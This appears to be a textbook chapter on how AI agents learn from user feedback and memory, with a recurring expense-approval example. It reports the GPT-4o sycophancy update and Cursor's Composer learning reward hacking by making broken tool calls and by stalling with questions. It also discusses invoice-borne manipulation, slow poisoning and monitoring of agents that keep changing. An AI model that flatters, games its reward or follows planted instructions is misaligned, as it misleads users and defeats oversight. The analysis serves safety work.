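An agent's users also produce feedback, without being hired to label anything. They press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, correct a cost category, accept a suggestion, or give up and do the job themselves. The volume of feedback can be very large. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report that the model that makes suggestions in the code editor Cursor handles over 400 million requests a day.

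Such feedback is biased by who responds. Suppose the expense agent asks 1,000 users to confirm a payment, and 900 are content while 100 are annoyed. If 1% of the content users and 20% of the annoyed ones leave a rating, the developer receives 9 positive ratings and 20 negative ones. The ratings are 69% negative although 90% of users were content, and collecting more ratings in the same way won't correct the bias.

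Feedback also favors what pleases people at the time. A user in a hurry may prefer an agent that pays without asking, and the company may not find a mistaken transfer until weeks later. Accepted suggestions and edits partly avoid the bias toward users who leave ratings, since other users also accept or reject suggestions, but they still favor what pleases people at the time.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

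In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning with several weighted reward signals. This update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

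Testing changes separately can miss a problem that appears only when they are combined. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 point more than a flattering one, and two planned changes each add 0.6 points to the flattering answer. The honest answer still leads by 0.4 points with either change alone, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 with both.

OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests in its release process measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in the A/B test also seemed to like it. The measures in OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to training. Flattery that pleased users could therefore raise both the reward and the test result. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the test results and released the update.

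The release began on Thursday 24 April and was complete the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it quickly reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

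OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also plans an optional early-access phase for some updates. This is the company's own account, and it includes no measurements of how sycophantic either version was.

An A/B test of the expense agent could go wrong in the same way if it measured only user satisfaction, since users might prefer the version that had stopped asking. The developer also needs a measure that doesn't depend on what users like, such as the share of supplier payments with a recorded approval.

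### Training on acceptance every few hours

Cursor trains on user feedback much more often than most developers. A simplified version of the reward for its suggestion model, Tab, gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model gains by showing a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) shows that users accepted about as many suggestions as before, assuming the same amount of use, and saw fewer that they didn't want.

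*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar process for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, updates all the model's weights, tests the new version for significant regressions and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. In an A/B test, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

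Cursor also disclosed two regressions in the post. It had been discarding examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward, which prevented a sharp fall in the share of responses with edits.

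Something very similar to the second regression could happen to the expense agent. It could learn to ask about everything to avoid blame, or to stop asking because questions irritate users. Either way, its questions would no longer depend on whether a payment needs approval. Separately tracking how often it asks about payments above and below the limit would reveal both problems.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, and that raising the reward makes the model better if the reward truly captures what users want. The GPT-4o update shows how easily a reward can fail to do that. Cursor's post doesn't report how many versions failed the regression check or how well the model kept its older behaviours. At one version every five hours, Cursor could release about 34 a week. If each version lost 0.1 points on the same behaviour, no single check would detect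 the drop, but the loss would reach 3.4 points in a week. As with margins, only a comparison with one fixed older version would show the total.

### Changing the weights or storing text

The developer can also store a preference as text instead of changing the weights. The text can go into the agent's standing instructions or into a memory, a collection of notes that the agent searches for ones that seem relevant. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, reports that these agents adapt mostly this way.

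| | Training the weights | Storing text |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Labels, training and tests for each update | Little to write, but more text to read in every run |
| Reversal | Restoring the old version also removes useful changes | The developer can delete or edit one entry |
| Privacy | Deleting a recording leaves its influence on the weights | Deleting an entry removes it, but until then it may expose private details |
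| Reliability | Needs no reminder, but later training can weaken it | Works only if the agent finds the entry and follows it |

Storing what an agent learns as notes in memory avoids overwriting old weights, but the agent must then divide its attention between old and new notes. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) tested this in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* with a language model whose weights never changed. In a text simulation of a household, the agent worked through 200 tasks of the form "put X in Y" and then 200 of the form "put a clean X in Y".

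When the memory held full records of earlier runs, experience with the first kind of task lowered success on the second from 80.5% to 71.0%, because the old records left out the cleaning step. When the memory held short general lessons instead, success rose from 65.5% to 72.0%. The final scores are almost equal, so the lessons transferred better partly because their starting score was lower. Most of the drop with full records came from tasks that the agent couldn't solve without memory, where success fell by 26.1 points. With only 100 test cases for each kind of task, differences of a few points may be noise.

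The expense agent could generalise wrongly from one example, as it could with self-distillation. After retrieving a record of a permitted 12-euro purchase, it might pay a supplier without asking.

An agent can also damage its notes by rewriting them. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents that kept revising their lessons as new experience arrived scored 17 to 38 points lower than agents that drew lessons from all the experience at once. A developer should therefore keep the company's payment rule in its original wording rather than let the agent summarise it.

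Sorting notes by task can reduce interference. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), retrieving only notes from the same family of code-repair tasks raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. In a larger set of runs, sorted memory scored 0.063 higher than shared memory and 0.055 higher than memory that never changed, so adding to the shared memory was slightly worse than not learning at all. None of the 63 new skills the agent accepted proved harmful, but by the calculation used for the 300 payment trials, the true harmful share could still be nearly 5%.

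*SCLATE* (2026) reports more favourable results. Over 30 simulated workdays, every memory setup improved the results of all ten models tested. But adding a separate memory system to an agent's built-in notes lowered the score in 11 of 50 combinations.

The choice of tasks may explain some of these differences. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares controlled sequences, built so that later tasks can reuse solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier ones, with ordinary sequences that offer no such guarantee. On the controlled sequences, memory designs differed clearly in how well they adapted. On ordinary sequences and held-out tasks, the gains were often small, and memory sometimes made the agent worse. A developer who picks the design that adapts best on controlled sequences may therefore get one that reuses old experience where it doesn't apply.

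*Continual Learning Bench* (2026) measures stability and plasticity separately. Stability is the gain on the first task after conditions change, before any feedback on the new conditions, and plasticity is the further gain as feedback arrives. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a simple notepad gave the most stable learning but adapted less well to new information. Keeping earlier interactions in the prompt gave faster adaptation. The paper also reports that agents frequently overfit to immediate observations. For example, an expense agent might treat one user's impatience on a busy day as a new rule.

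*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing whether memory helps by comparing the agent with a version whose memory is frozen, and by tracking which entries are kept, how highly they rank in retrieval and whether the agent uses them. For the payment rule, the developer could log whether the agent had the relevant note in its context each time it paid.

### Preferences in real conversations

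People rarely state their preferences as clear rules. *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models find and use preferences in 2,500 real conversations between people and chatbots, each 6 to 249 turns long. The models had to extract personal information, update it after a new conversation, retrieve the right entry from a large collection and use it in an answer.

The best model had an F1 score of 0.67 out of 1 on extraction and 0.78 on updating. F1 combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of true items found. Two human annotators working independently scored only 0.76 and 0.84 against each other, so much of the difficulty lies in the conversations themselves. DeepSeek-v3.2 scored highest on extraction, but it also wrote the first draft of the reference answers and judged the results. Its lead over GPT-5.2 was only 0.002, which is too small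 to support ranking one above the other.

GPT-4.1-mini recovered 55% of the preferences that users stated directly, but less than 1% of those they only implied. With 1,000 irrelevant entries in the collection, the best language models still found the right entry over 94% of the time, while a standard method based on text similarity did so 49% of the time and a keyword search 21%.

One part of AlpsBench tests whether a model respects a constraint that the user set earlier in the conversation, which is close to the expense agent's problem. DeepSeek-v3.2 did so 94% of the time and GPT-5.2 91%. These rates would be far too low for a payment rule, though newer models may do better and the AI judge was not always right.

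Adding EverMemOS, the strongest of seven memory systems, raised GPT-4.1-mini's score for using facts about the user from 0.41 to 0.72 but lowered its score for respecting constraints from 0.79 to 0.73. All seven systems made the model worse at distinguishing real facts about a user from role-play. Xiao and colleagues call this "personalization bias", meaning the model relies too heavily on what the memory supplies.

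### Whose new preference counts

AlpsBench's update task concerns one user at a time, so the newest statement can reasonably replace an older one. In a company, the person who spoke last may not have the authority to change a rule. An employee can ask the expense agent for shorter questions but can't waive the finance department's rule about suppliers. Text on an invoice shouldn't be able to change any rule, even if it is addressed to the agent.

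A workable system would store each preference with the name of the person who set it, the date and the cases it covers. A new preference would replace an old one only if it came from the same person or from someone with authority over that rule. Stricter rules could take effect at once while looser ones wait for confirmation, because an agent that wrongly accepts a stricter rule asks a few needless questions, but one that wrongly accepts a looser rule can lose the company money.

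Asking for confirmation also helps the agent tell whether a user has changed their mind or made a mistake. The agent might reply, "Until now I have asked before every payment. Should I stop asking below 50 euros, or only for this purchase?" A user who has changed their mind will usually repeat the instruction, while one who misspoke will correct it. The reply also shows how far the change extends, which a single thumbs-down can't show.

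Manipulation is harder to detect, because an attacker can be as consistent as an honest manager. The agent should therefore confirm claimed changes through a separate channel. Suppose that each year the company loosens its spending rule twice and the agent receives ten false claims of such a change. Only 17% of the claims (2 out of 12) are then genuine. If genuine changes always pass a check in the finance department's system and false ones pass 1% of the time, about 95% of confirmed claims are genuine (2 out of 2.1).

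Slow manipulation could still get through. The 2026 forum post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that an attacker can feed harmful examples to a learning agent one at a time, which makes them harder to catch than in a dataset that a provider filters all at once. The developer should compare the agent's current rules with the last version someone approved, not just with yesterday's.

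The agent can also cause the change it appears to observe. For example, users who face thirty approval requests a day may start approving them without reading. If most approvals take less than a second, they are poor evidence that people want fewer checks. These rules are only a proposal, and no known study has tested them on an agent that learns from several people with different authority.

### When test results go out of date

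Every test described so far applies to a particular version of the agent. In her keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, given at the CoLLAS conference in 2025 and again in 2026, Stephanie Chan points out that many methods for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single, unchanging base model. If a thorough test takes two weeks and a new version appears every five hours, 67 newer versions could appear before the test finishes.

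*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* makes the argument in more detail. At present, developers can test a model thoroughly and then release that same model. An agent that keeps learning may have months of memories by the time a problem arises, and developers can't easily produce those memories in advance, because each one depends on what the agent did before. Testing with artificial memories or at regular intervals is possible but expensive. Hu and colleagues found that an unchanged model did much better or worse depending on what its memory held, which supports the basic point.

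According to the post, the risk is much greater when updates can take the agent arbitrarily far from the version that passed the tests, and when people can't read what has changed. Repeated changes to the weights can have both problems, while a length-limited page of notes has neither. Notes shared among many agents carry a different risk, because one bad entry can spread to all of them. The post suggests withholding each update until a monitor has approved the output it is based on, and adding regular training on the intended character for any model whose weights change during use.

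Continual learning could also make agents safer. When an agent misbehaves in an unfamiliar situation, the developer could quickly correct it through training, which the post suggests may be more robust than adding a line to the system prompt. Readable notes would give monitors more to check, and an agent that remembers its past actions could explain them better, if it is honest. But according to the post, methods that teach new skills well may not work as well for alignment. The post reports no measurements to support its claims about either the risks or the benefits.

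The expense agent's developer could rerun the payment tests every week, using a copy of the memory the agent has built up in real use, with private details replaced. A program can check the log for approvals, so testing 300 payment screens a week would need no new human labels.
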